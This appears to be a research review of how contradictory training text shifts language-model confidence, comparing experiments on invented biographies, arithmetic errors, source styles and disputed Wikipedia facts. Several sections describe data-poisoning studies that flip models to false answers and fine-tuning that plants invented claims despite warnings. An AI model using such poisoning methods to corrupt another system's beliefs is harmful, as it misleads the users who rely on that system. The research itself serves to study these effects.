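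Individual facts are much less balanced. The average gap between the two answers, whichever was ahead, was 0.270, or about 0.635 against 0.365 if they share nearly all the probability. With two other wordings of the prompt, the average gap was about 0.36, or roughly 0.68 against 0.32. The model therefore often favored one answer for a particular person, even though it had seen both equally often and the differences cancelled out on average.

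Entropy barely changes with these differences. A split of 0.635 to 0.365 has an entropy of 0.95 bits, almost the same as the 1 bit of an even split. A plot of confidence against contradiction rate should therefore show the spread between facts as well as the average. Training order could be one cause of the spread, since Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to give the answer they learned last.

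### Conflicts with facts a model already knows

Other experiments introduce contradictions after a model has learned the facts. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write texts supporting either the original claim or a false one. In one example, the original claim is that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award, and the false one is that she received a Hugo Award, a science fiction prize.

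They continued training three models on mixtures of these texts, using 1.06 billion tokens each time. The models then answered questions with four options: the original answer, the substituted one and two unrelated ones. The table shows how often each model chose the original answer.

| Model | No conflicting text | 33% conflicting | 50% conflicting | 60% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.4% | 36.5% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
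| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 36.4% | 31.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 70.8% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 61.0% |

Every increase in conflicting text lowered the score. LLaMA and Mistral fell 18 and 22 points with the first increase, to 33%, but only another 4 and 7 points between 33% and 60%. Qwen fell about 10 points in total, so the pattern of decline differed even among models that went through the same procedure.

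Frequency matching doesn't predict the early drop if every fact has the same mixture. When a third of the texts about a fact contradict it, the texts supporting the original answer still outnumber the others two to one, so the model should keep choosing that answer. But Su and colleagues give the mixture for the whole corpus, and it may have varied between facts. A fact that appeared only in a conflicting text would have a contradiction rate of 100% in the new data, even in the 33% corpus. Many such facts could explain a sharp early drop.

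The experiment also mixes three kinds of conflict: misinformation, new claims dated in the future, and claims about a different person with the same name. Only the misinformation clearly contradicts the original claim, since Anne Hathaway, for example, could have won an Emmy in 2010 and still win a Hugo in 2033.

Every run uses the same number of tokens, so replacing the original texts with conflicting ones also reduces the support for the original answer. The models trained without conflicting text chose the original answer only 54–71% of the time, which suggests that their recall was already poor. Difficulty with the question format is unlikely to be the reason, because all three models chose the original answer at least 93% of the time when the prompt included a text supporting it, whatever mixture they had trained on.

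### Poisoned text about well-known facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used even better established facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They paired each correct answer with a false one (here, Marseille) and wrote texts in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. They then continued training Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 52 of these items and recorded how often the models "flipped" to the false answer.

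With 10% poisoned text, the models flipped 21–28% of the time. At 50%, most flipped more than 60% of the time, and at 90% and 100%, they flipped 79–91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 3-billion-weight model flipped least, and the 7-billion-weight model flipped most when nearly all the text was poisoned.

These figures would be much easier to interpret if Churina and colleagues had stated outright what the clean text was about. They define the poison ratio as the proportion of poisoned to clean examples. They built the dataset from pairs of true and false answers, which suggests that the clean examples restate the same facts as the poisoned ones. If they do, the contradiction rate for each fact is about 10% in the 10% condition. If the clean examples concern other facts, every new mention of a poisoned fact is false in all the conditions, and the conditions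 differ only in the amount of poison.

The results don't fit frequency matching well on the first interpretation. If the models' replies reflect their probabilities, the flip rate should be 10% in the 10% condition and 50% in the 50% condition. The models had presumably read about Paris many times before, which should lower both figures. If that earlier knowledge is why flips stop at around 85% when all the new text is false, multiplying each figure by 85% gives expected rates of only about 9% and 43%. The measured rates are well above both.

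If a model always writes its most probable answer, the 10% condition should produce almost no flips, and at 50% the model's earlier knowledge should make the true answer more probable. The excess flips would be easier to explain if the clean text concerned other facts. A conference abstract for the same project, also called *Layer of Truth*, lists the poison-to-clean ratio and the total number of poisoned tokens as separate factors, but gives no figures for either.

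The scoring could also have raised the flip rates. No condition with 0% poison is reported, so some of the errors at 10% may have existed before training. For example, on a question about what hockey players hit, one model answered "no" before training when asked whether the object was a puck, and "hockey stick" when given a list of options that did not include it.

The same list includes replies that the paper counts as successfully poisoned even though they don't name the false answer, "ball". One describes the object as "a small, hard disc made of vulcanized rubber", which is a puck. Another says only that it is time to celebrate. These appendix examples don't show how common such replies were in the main results, but they are a good reason to read the transcripts before treating a flip as a change in confidence.

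The wording of the question also made a large difference. For the hockey question, the answer to a sentence-completion prompt flipped in the 10% condition, while the answer to a direct question flipped only when all the text was poisoned. The direct question also produced a clear "ball" where the completion prompt produced a description of a disc. Different formats would therefore give different curves for the same fact.

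Susceptibility also varied between facts. Across model sizes and poison ratios, the same few questions were repeatedly among the most affected, and another few were repeatedly among the least affected. A flip rate of 60% may therefore mean that about 60% of the facts flip nearly every time, rather than that each fact has a 60% chance of flipping.

### Does confidence return when nearly all the text is false?

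Churina and colleagues also report that the 3-billion-parameter model's ambiguity rate fell from 35% when 10% of the text was poisoned to 15% when all of it was. They conclude that poisoned text replaces the model's original belief with a confident false one instead of making the model uncertain.

The paper doesn't define an ambiguous reply. It may mean one that gives neither the correct answer nor the false one, in which case the correct answers can be estimated by subtraction. The model with 3 billion weights had the lowest flip rate, 21% in the 10% condition, which would leave about 44% of its replies correct. That would be a very poor result on well-known facts after training on text that was 90% clean. It would suggest that the training disrupted the model's replies in general, and that some of the later fall in ambiguity came from the model learning to write answers in the style of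 the training text.

Ambiguity may instead measure hesitation between the true and false answers. Under frequency matching with one rival answer, entropy is 0.47 bits at a contradiction rate of 10%, 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 at 100%, so hesitation should rise until 50% and then fall. Churina and colleagues report a steady fall in ambiguity, which does not match the predicted rise. A fall between 50% and 100% would match the prediction, and it wouldn't be evidence against contradiction causing uncertainty, because text that always gives the same false answer doesn't contradict itself.

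A better test would use the log-likelihood difference at each ratio. Churina and colleagues define this measure and use it to compare questions, but don't report how its average changes with the share of poisoned text.

### Whether the results disagree

The experimental results appear to conflict. Krestnikov finds a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, while Churina and colleagues find that false text easily overturns correct answers. Conflicting biographies make models uncertain, but the ambiguity rate falls as poisoned text increases.

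All of the experiments include a condition at 50%, so this is the fairest place to compare them.

| Experiment | What the 50% applies to | What the model had to go on besides the counted mentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov, random errors | Each problem | Rules learned from other problems | Correct share of 56.3% |
| Krestnikov, one false rule | The whole corpus | A true rule and a false one | Correct solution wins 47.2% of pairs |
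| *Where Knowledge Collides* | Each conflicted person | Nothing about the person | Each answer wins for about half of the people |
| Su and colleagues | The whole corpus | Pretraining on real facts | Original answer chosen 32–65% of the time |
| Churina and colleagues | The training examples | Pretraining on well-known facts | False answer given over 60% of the time by most models |

The invented biographies come closest to the derivation's conditions, and their result agrees with the derivation. The result for one false rule also agrees, apart from a small difference that length probably explains. The correct share for random errors is above the baseline, but those models could use arithmetic as well as counting.

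The two findings on uncertainty probably don't conflict, because they cover different ranges of contradiction. *Where Knowledge Collides* compares a contradiction rate of 50% with a rate of 0, and entropy should rise between them. In the other finding, ambiguity falls as the rate rises from 10% to 100%. A single curve that peaks in the middle could produce both findings, although it wouldn't explain the high ambiguity at 10%.

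The high flip rate in the poisoning experiment is harder to reconcile with the rest, because frequency matching and earlier knowledge would both lead to fewer flips at 50%. The scoring and the content of the clean text remain possible explanations until someone repeats the experiment with a 0% condition and a known contradiction rate for each fact. The results from Su and colleagues cannot settle the question, because their models differ so much from one another even without conflicting text.

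### The unmeasured part of the curve

Experiments are easy to compare at a rate of 50%, but that point gives very little information about the shape of the curve, because every plausible curve passes through 0.50 when there is one rival and the names are interchangeable. The table shows three such curves, calculated from the regression with *a* equal to 0.

| Contradiction rate | Weak response to the balance of mentions, *b* = 0.5 | Frequency matching, *b* = 1 | Exaggerated majority, *b* = 2 |
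|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The curves differ most at low contradiction rates. If *b* is 0.5, one contradicting mention in 50 lowers confidence to 0.88. If *b* is 2, the contradicting minority barely lowers confidence until it is quite large. None of the experiments described here measures the probability of an invented fact's reference answer at a known contradiction rate between 0 and 50%. The 10% condition of Churina and colleagues and the 33% condition of Su and colleagues fall in this range, but both use real facts and count replies rather than measure probability.

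Filling the gap should not take a large experiment. At a contradiction rate of 10%, the logit of the model's confidence is 1.1 if *b* is 0.5 and 2.2 if *b* is 1. If the logit varies between facts with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 facts has a standard error of 0.1. Even if variation between training runs tripled that error, the two curves would be easy to tell apart. Confidence would also have to be near 1 in the 0% condition, because incomplete learning can by itself produce a flat curve.

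The true curve may not follow the regression. A model might treat a few contradicting mentions as noise, so that its confidence stays near 1 up to a contradiction rate of perhaps 20% and then drops quickly. A researcher should therefore plot the average confidence at each rate before fitting a line, and test extra rates below 10% if the early points suggest a threshold. A rate of 2% requires at least 50 mentions of each fact.

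Rates above 50% matter mainly when there are several rivals, because with only one, swapping the names of the reference and rival answers turns a rate of 60% into one of 40%. Krestnikov measured the correct share at these rates for mathematics, but the number of errors rose together with the contradiction rate. Holding the rate at 60% while increasing the number of rivals from one to six would show whether the reference answer keeps a probability of 0.40 when it changes from the second most common answer to the most common.

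## Why the same contradiction rate can give different confidence

Experiments have found several conditions that change a model's answers even when the numbers of true and false answers in the training data stay the same. These include whether the false answers follow a pattern and whether they come early or late in training. Frequency matching doesn't account for these effects because it treats all mentions of a fact as interchangeable.

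This complicates the crossed design, because sensitive subjects probably differ from neutral ones in the same ways. A wrong name for the chair of a flood inquiry may be a typing error, but wrong claims about a gun inquiry are more likely to come from people who repeat one story in many places, and fact-checkers may attach warnings to that story. If a researcher reproduces these patterns in the synthetic corpus, the model's confidence in sensitive and neutral facts will differ at the same contradiction rate, and the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of sensitivity.

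### False answers that follow a rule

Krestnikov compared random and coherent contradiction, with one wrong solution for every correct one in both cases. In the random case, a program makes a separate mistake in each mathematics problem, while in the coherent case it applies one false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule expands *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, which turns 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* into 2*x* + 5 instead of 2*x* + 15.

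Frequency matching would give a correct share of 50% in both cases. In the model with 86 million weights, the correct share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. Most or all of the second figure's shortfall comes from length, and the share rises to 49.3% on problems where both solutions are equally long. The model therefore modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but not to solutions that consistently followed the false rule. A second corpus, built with a different generator, gave 59.4% and 50.1%.

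The results for smaller models are less clear. A model with 12 million weights preferred correct solutions to random errors on the second corpus (57.6%) but not on the first.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions. At 86 million weights, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. Some of that gap may only reflect that random errors spread probability over many wrong answers, while the false rule concentrates it on one.

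The pattern need not be mathematical. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46–49% of pairs.

### When the model can predict the false answer

A further experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, changed how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. Each wrong solution added an offset to a product. In the random version, the program drew a new wrong answer each time. In the learnable version, it looked up the offset in a table of ten entries, using the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, if the entry for 7 were 3, the wrong answer to 12 × 17 would always be 207 instead of 204, and a model that had learned the table could predict it.

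Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits, and the hardest uses all the numbers in the problem. Krestnikov tested the models on new problems and scored every version except the single rule against the same list of wrong answers, which averages about 17.5 per problem. The table gives the results for the models with 474 million weights.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Correct share, all listed errors | Correct share, the one error selected |
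|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% | – |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| From all the numbers | 54.8% | 92.9% |

The last column shows how well the model had learned to predict the wrong answer. Suppose a frequency-matching model can narrow the wrong answer to ten equally likely options. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer has 0.50/0.55, or 91%, of its combined probability with any one wrong answer. If the model can predict the exact wrong answer, that share is 50%. The last column therefore shows that the model had partly learned the one-digit rule and had hardly learned the three-digit rule.

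Half of the solutions are wrong in each corpus, but the correct share is 11.5 points lower with the one-digit rule than with random errors. The models with 3.08 billion weights show a similar drop, from 56.6% to 43.7%. Not all of the drop is due to predictability, because the one-, two- and three-digit versions take their errors from ten table entries, while the random version uses the whole list. Even the three-digit rule, which is barely learned, gives a correct share of 48.8%. Among the versions that share the table, the difference is only 5 or 6 points.

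A correct share below 50% could again mean either that the model prefers the false system or that it learned the correct answer poorly. From the two columns, I estimate that the model gave about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 23% to the wrong answer that the table selects, and 33% to other wrong answers. These figures are rough because averages of shares don't combine exactly. Incomplete learning seems to me the more likely explanation, since about a third of the probability went to errors that the table would never select for that problem. Krestnikov leaves the question open because the runs saved only ratios of probabilities and the two corpora contain different problems.

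### Withdrawn claims and an exception

Krestnikov started from the idea that training might favour the truth over errors that are hard to compress, because a model can store a consistent false rule in little space but has to memorise thousands of unrelated mistakes one by one. The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first version, which were that the preference for correct solutions grows with the length of the description the false system needs, that this preference appears at every model size, and that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance.

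One test of the compression idea used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets. In models with 86 million weights, the correct share rose from 55.6% with one offset to 71.8% with 64 when measured against the one wrong answer in the corpus, as the idea predicts. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every wrong answer the rule could have produced. The apparent rise came from models that had not learned the longer tables and spread their probability over the entries.

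The same test produced an exception when the rule used one offset. That rule is a single consistent falsehood, so the correct share should have been 50%, but it was 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Length can't explain this because the solutions were almost equally long. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, which may contribute, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result. Models trained on coherent errors usually show no preference for the truth, but it isn't known which features of a false rule determine whether they do.

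### Drawing rival names the same way

A model can't calculate who chaired an inquiry as it can a sum, but a pattern among the false answers could still affect its confidence. Suppose that every false sentence about a gun-control inquiry names the town's police chief as chair, while false sentences about flood-control inquiries name random people. If other sentences in the corpus identify the police chiefs, the model can predict the false answer even for an inquiry it has barely memorised. Its confidence in the real chair would then probably be lower for gun control, and *g* would be negative even if the subject itself had no effect.

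The researcher should therefore draw the rival claims for sensitive and neutral subjects by the same procedure. A simple check is to train a small classifier to guess the rival claim from the rest of the corpus. The classifier should do equally badly on both kinds of subject.

### Sources and writing styles

Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments mostly used LLaMA-2-7B, which is now an old model, but few experiments isolate the source of a claim so directly. Their preference score is the percentage of test statements for which the model gives a higher probability to the version from one style. With five texts on each side, the score would be 50% if style didn't matter.

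The newspaper version beat the novel version 63.9% of the time, and scientific reports beat novels 61.8% of the time. Newspapers beat social media posts 60.7% of the time, and text without spelling mistakes beat text with them 59.5% of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. These are averages, and results varied considerably by type of fact. Newspapers beat novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers.

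The model's preference for the newspaper version doesn't seem to come only from the test statements resembling newspaper prose. When Li and colleagues rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time.

Like pair accuracy, the score counts wins and ignores their size. If the log-likelihood differences have a standard deviation of 1, a win rate of 63.9% corresponds to an average difference of 0.36, which would raise confidence from 0.50 to 0.59. If the reference answers appeared in newspaper style for neutral facts and in novel style for sensitive ones, and the rival answers appeared in the opposite styles, confidence in the two kinds of fact would differ by about 0.7 on the logit scale. That is larger than many real effects of sensitivity are likely to be.

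### How a source gains weight

Li and colleagues think that models favour newspapers because other texts tend to match what newspapers report. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers, A and B, and divided the people described into two sets. For each person in the evidence set, an A text and a B text gave conflicting details, and some unattributed texts matched one of the two. Each person in the test set had only an A text and a B text.

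When five unattributed texts in the evidence set backed each side, the preference score for the test set was close to 50%. As the share of texts backing A rose, the model increasingly favoured A's version of the test people too. With nine texts backing A and one backing the other side, this preference grew with each pass through the data until about the tenth.

The same method worked on the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal backing, and reversed when a nine-to-one majority backed the novels.

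The contradiction rate for the test people was 50% throughout, and nothing in the texts about them favoured either version. The model's preference came from texts about other people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar result with random tags.

The cue can also be subtle. In one version, all the texts cited the same newspaper, and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The models still learned which group to favour, so a researcher can't assume that a source label is harmless just because it looks uninformative.

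The crossed design is safest without source names, and with the same templates assigned at random to sensitive and neutral facts and to supporting and contradicting mentions. If the experiment needs named sources, each one should cover both kinds of subject equally and agree with the majority equally often on both. Otherwise, the model could learn to give less weight to a newspaper that writes mainly about guns and is often contradicted by other texts, which would lower confidence even in gun-control facts that nobody disputes.

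In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. A style imbalance that hardly affects a pilot on a small model could therefore have a large effect in a main experiment on a larger one.

### Warnings that a claim is false

People often mention a false claim to reject it, especially on charged subjects. Suppose 12 sentences say Maren Tolvik studied at Oskerby, and another 8 repeat the claim that she studied at Vandrel with a note that it is untrue. A careful reader would find no contradiction, but counting the sentences that link her to each place gives a contradiction rate of 40%.

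Experiments on an effect called Negation Neglect suggest that fine-tuned models can behave as if warnings that a document is false weren't there. Researchers wrote documents that reported six invented claims as fact, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warned that the story was fabricated. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on each claim and asked it 50 questions of four types. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

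| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without fine-tuning | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by only 3.8 points, although the same model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Even when documents described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, the belief rate of a smaller Qwen model rose from 12% to over 97%.

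Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim did work, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The researchers tried this with two claims and got belief rates of 0% for one and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. The model denied this claim in conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap. The test of learned confidence, completing a sentence about Tolvik's degree, is also a gap-filling task, so repeated denials could raise the probability of Vandrel even in a model that would deny the claim if asked.

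The researchers' partial explanation is that training on the documents alone seems to favour the simpler solution of treating the claim as true. When they added 150 questions with answers that denied the claim, a model could learn to deny it while still predicting the documents well. But when they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model soon went back to believing the claim.

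This may not carry over well to ordinary pretraining. Chatbots describe Harry Potter as fictional despite training on a lot of text about him, possibly because many documents openly discuss the books as fiction. That is closer to a denial within the sentence than to a warning label. Also, nearly all the documents in the experiments asserted one claim, whereas a contradictory corpus contains plenty of text giving the other answer.

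The simplest solution for the crossed design is to leave out warnings. A researcher who wants them should attach them, with the same wording, to the same share of sensitive and neutral mentions, and record those mentions separately from ordinary contradictions. Suppose instead that only the gun-control facts had mentions with warnings, and that the researcher counted those mentions as agreeing with the reference answer. If the model ignored the warnings, its confidence in those facts could be 0.60 at a supposed contradiction rate of 0, and sensitivity would seem to be the cause.

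### Earlier and later mentions

When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer partway through training, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. Over all of training, the fact was contradicted about half the time, as in *Where Knowledge Collides*, where the two versions were mixed together. Mixing them gave an even split, whereas models trained on one answer and then the other gave the later one almost every time.

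The comparison is a little rough because Davidson and colleagues trained in each phase until the model had learned the facts or reached a limit, so the two answers may not have had equal exposure. They also measured accuracy, not probability. Still, the difference between an even split and almost always giving the later answer is probably too large for unequal exposure to explain.

The model still accepts the old answer. The new sentences never mention that answer, so nothing in the training text trains the model to reject it. A researcher would find almost no confidence left in the old answer when measuring by completion, but plenty when using yes/no verification.

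Davidson and colleagues looked for something similar in commercial models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the US. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the gap approached five weeks. This fits the idea that models retain old answers, but they could also be confusing neighbouring dates. Gemini 3 Flash made the mistake about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks, which suggests that confusion explains at least part of the error.

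The order of training data can lower a model's confidence even without a contradiction. After models learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Larger models and models trained longer on the invented facts retained more.

A program that generates a synthetic corpus should therefore shuffle the sentences from all subjects together. If it wrote the flood-control sentences first and the gun-control sentences last, and shuffled only within each subject, the model would have trained on the gun-control facts more recently and might be more confident about them.

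Shuffling still leaves some facts with a contradiction as their last mention and others with the original answer. At a contradiction rate of 40%, the last mention is a contradiction for about 40% of facts, and with 100 facts in a cell that share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The researcher can record which answer came last for each fact and add it to the regression. This should remove some of the scatter in confidence between facts and would also show whether recency matters in a mixed corpus.

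### Contradictions inside one document

Each training document had two paragraphs about a person, and Kim and colleagues changed 1%, 5% or 10% of the details in the first. To test the effect, they gave the model a prompt containing a false biography of someone from the training text. The model could answer from the prompt or from memory.

One experiment used a training corpus in which some people appear much more often than others. When the documents contained no contradictions, the model mostly answered questions about the most frequent people with the answer given in the prompt, even for facts it knew very well. With a 1% contradiction rate, the model also followed the prompt at first, but later in training it switched to answering from memory.

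| Details changed in the first paragraph | Answer from memory | Answer from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 1.75% |

The likely reason is that copying stops being the best strategy. When the model predicts the second paragraph, copying the detail from the first is right 99% of the time. Once the model can recall the person's details more reliably than that, recall predicts better than copying. If the details never change between paragraphs, copying is always right, and training never favors recall over it.

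Yet learned confidence hardly changed. In the corpus where everybody appears equally often, with no biography in the prompt, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.998 without contradictions and 0.997 with a 1% rate of changes. The contradictions did have a very large effect on whether a contrary text could change the model's answer. Anyone who tests confidence by giving a model a document to read, or by letting it search the web, is partly measuring this effect.

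As the models came to rely on memory, they got worse at using the prompt even for people they had never seen, where memory is useless. This side effect could also mislead an experimenter. By the end of training, they answered only 31.5% of these questions correctly at the 1% setting and 14.1% at the 10% setting. When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the figures were 84.0% and 57.4%. Kim and colleagues think the rare people preserve the skill, because the model never learns them well enough to do without the prompt. Models trained on that corpus also continued to follow the prompt about rare people while relying on memory for common ones.

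Documents on charged subjects probably contain more internal contradictions, since news articles often quote both sides. If a researcher imitated this by putting two conflicting names for the chair of a gun-control inquiry in one document, while keeping the flood-control contradictions in separate documents, the model could copy some of the gun-control answers and would get less practice at recalling them. Kim and colleagues applied the changes to everybody at the same rate, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to rely on the prompt for one subject but not another.

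Both kinds of subject therefore need the same arrangement, and the easiest is to put one mention in each document. Even then, training software often joins short documents to fill the model's input. If an input of 512 tokens holds about 34 sentences, roughly 3% of the mentions in the 20,000-sentence corpus will share an input with another mention of the same fact. That shouldn't bias the comparison if the researcher shuffles the documents for all subjects together, but blocking attention between documents avoids the problem completely.

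### Fixing a condition or varying it

Holding all these conditions fixed lets *g* measure the effect of the subject itself, but it also makes the corpus less like real text. If charged subjects lower a model's confidence mainly because the opposing claims are organised and come from distinctive sources, a carefully balanced experiment will correctly show little or no effect of sensitivity, but the result won't predict how confident a model trained on real text will be.

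To find out how much each of the other conditions contributes, a researcher can train on the balanced corpus first and then on five variants, each changing one condition equally for sensitive and neutral facts. Varying all five conditions together would be impractical, because two levels of each would turn the ten cells into 320, and 1,000 facts would leave about three in each. Training on six corpora wouldn't show how the conditions combine, such as whether a warning works better late in training, but it would show which conditions have effects large enough to worry about.

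I would start with false answers that follow a pattern, because real disputes usually have an organised opposing side. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a pattern affects a model's confidence when the true answers are arbitrary names.

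## Whether the results can predict confidence on real controversial topics

To predict a model's confidence on a real dispute, a researcher would estimate how often the training text contradicts itself on the question, then apply the slope *b* from experiments on invented facts. This works only if large models trained on ordinary text respond to contradiction much as small models do in the experiments. Some experimental findings reappear in larger models, but mostly on uncontroversial subjects.

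### Findings that reappear in larger models

Kim and colleagues trained a small model on slightly inconsistent biographies. It learned to use facts in the prompt before it learned to recall facts from training, and when the two conflicted, it followed the prompt at first and its memory later. They then found the same sequence in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. It appeared at every size from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and by the end of training the larger models relied more heavily on memory.

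This is encouraging because Pythia was trained on ordinary text that nobody had arranged to produce the pattern. But Kim and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational. When they removed the contradictions from the invented biographies, the shift towards memory disappeared. They couldn't make the same comparison for Pythia because they had no version trained on text without contradictions. The result is also about which source a model follows, which is different from how confident it is when the prompt contains no evidence.

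Davidson and colleagues tested much larger models, from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families. They asked the models about closing prices from the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, for dates between 2002 and 2024. Share prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events generally get more coverage than older ones.

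In the fine-tuning experiments, the small models learned to recognise an invented fact before they could produce it. The large models were likewise better at recognising facts than producing them when coverage was low. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. With more coverage, both abilities improved and the gap closed, although for lottery numbers some gap remained every year.

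The facts in these tests vary in how often a model was exposed to them. A share has one closing price on a given day, sources presumably seldom disagree about it, and it isn't a sensitive subject. The tests therefore support using small models to study how exposure affects recall, but they provide very little evidence about controversy. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most requests for the less-covered facts, and Davidson and colleagues think its developer probably trained it to do so. Lottery numbers are neither sensitive nor disputed, so a chatbot's reluctance to answer may be unrelated to sensitivity or contradiction.

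*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) comes closer to real disagreement by giving models a claim with material from PubMed, Google and Wikipedia, then measuring the probability of the model's verdict. Confidence was highest when all three sources agreed, lower when only two did, and lowest when none did. The order was the same for LIAR, a collection of short political statements, although the differences were clearer for scientific and health claims. Disagreement can therefore lower confidence on political claims as well as neutral ones. But the models were given the conflicting texts along with the claim, and they may handle contradictions in their training data differently.

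### Weaker interventions on real facts

*Where Knowledge Collides* compares synthetic and real conflicts directly. In both, the competing answers affect the model's choice mainly in its last few layers. The results for the two kinds of conflict match less closely when the researchers try to change that choice.

*Where Knowledge Collides* ran the same prompt through two versions of each model, a conflicted one and a clean one trained without the contradicting texts. It then copied the activations of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, from the clean version into the conflicted one, and counted how often this changed the conflicted version's response from the contradicting answer to the original. A finer test copied the activations of only 30 attention heads, which are separate units within these layers.

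The real facts came from the *DYNAMICQA* dataset (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the share of answers that flipped.

| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
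| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Every model was harder to steer on the real facts. The paper explains this partly by the fact that synthetic conflicts involve more heads that support only one of the two answers. In OPT-2.7B, for example, an average of 13.9 such heads remained for each invented person and 7.1 for each real fact. The real answers had also appeared in ordinary pretraining text in ways the researchers couldn't control, which may have made the two answers harder to separate within the model.

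These results give good reason to doubt that a model stores real and synthetic conflicts in the same way. They are weaker evidence about confidence, because an intervention measures how easily an answer changes rather than how confident the model is in it.

Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. The researchers checked the first token of the answer for invented people but compared whole names for real facts, which is a stricter test. The "real" conflicts were also partly artificial, because the researchers created them by replacing the answer in a passage about a real fact. If their random selection followed the proportions in the dataset, only about 12% of the passages concerned disputable facts.

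The paper warns that conflicts added through fine-tuning may not resemble those that arise naturally in pretraining. The same warning applies to Krestnikov's evidence, which comes from small models trained mainly on mathematics and does not extend to commercial models. Real disputes may also have an organised opposing side, which random errors lack.

### Disputed facts in DynamicQA

The dataset contains 694 disputable questions, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 2,500 about static facts. For the disputable questions, Marjanović and colleagues searched the edit histories of articles from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for changes that another editor had reversed. They used the two competing words as the possible answers. One resulting question is which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most often.

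They removed edits by anonymous users to reduce vandalism, and dropped pairs of words that meant nearly the same thing. A language model then wrote the questions and people checked them. The checkers agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Marjanović and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion weights each. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated a score called semantic entropy from the probabilities of the groups. A higher score means the model is less certain.

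| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Changes over time | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Disputable | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

The score was about 7% higher on disputable facts than on static ones for Llama-2, 8% higher for Mistral, and practically the same for Qwen2. The paper concludes that models show more internal conflict about changing and disputable facts, but for disputable facts the differences are small and appear in only two of the three models.

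The scores are also hard to compare with entropy in the synthetic experiments. The ordinary entropy of ten sampled answers can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, yet these scores run from 10 to 19. The formula averages the negative log-probability of each group of answers, so both longer replies and disagreement between replies raise the score. If the models wrote longer answers to disputable questions, that alone could produce a gap.

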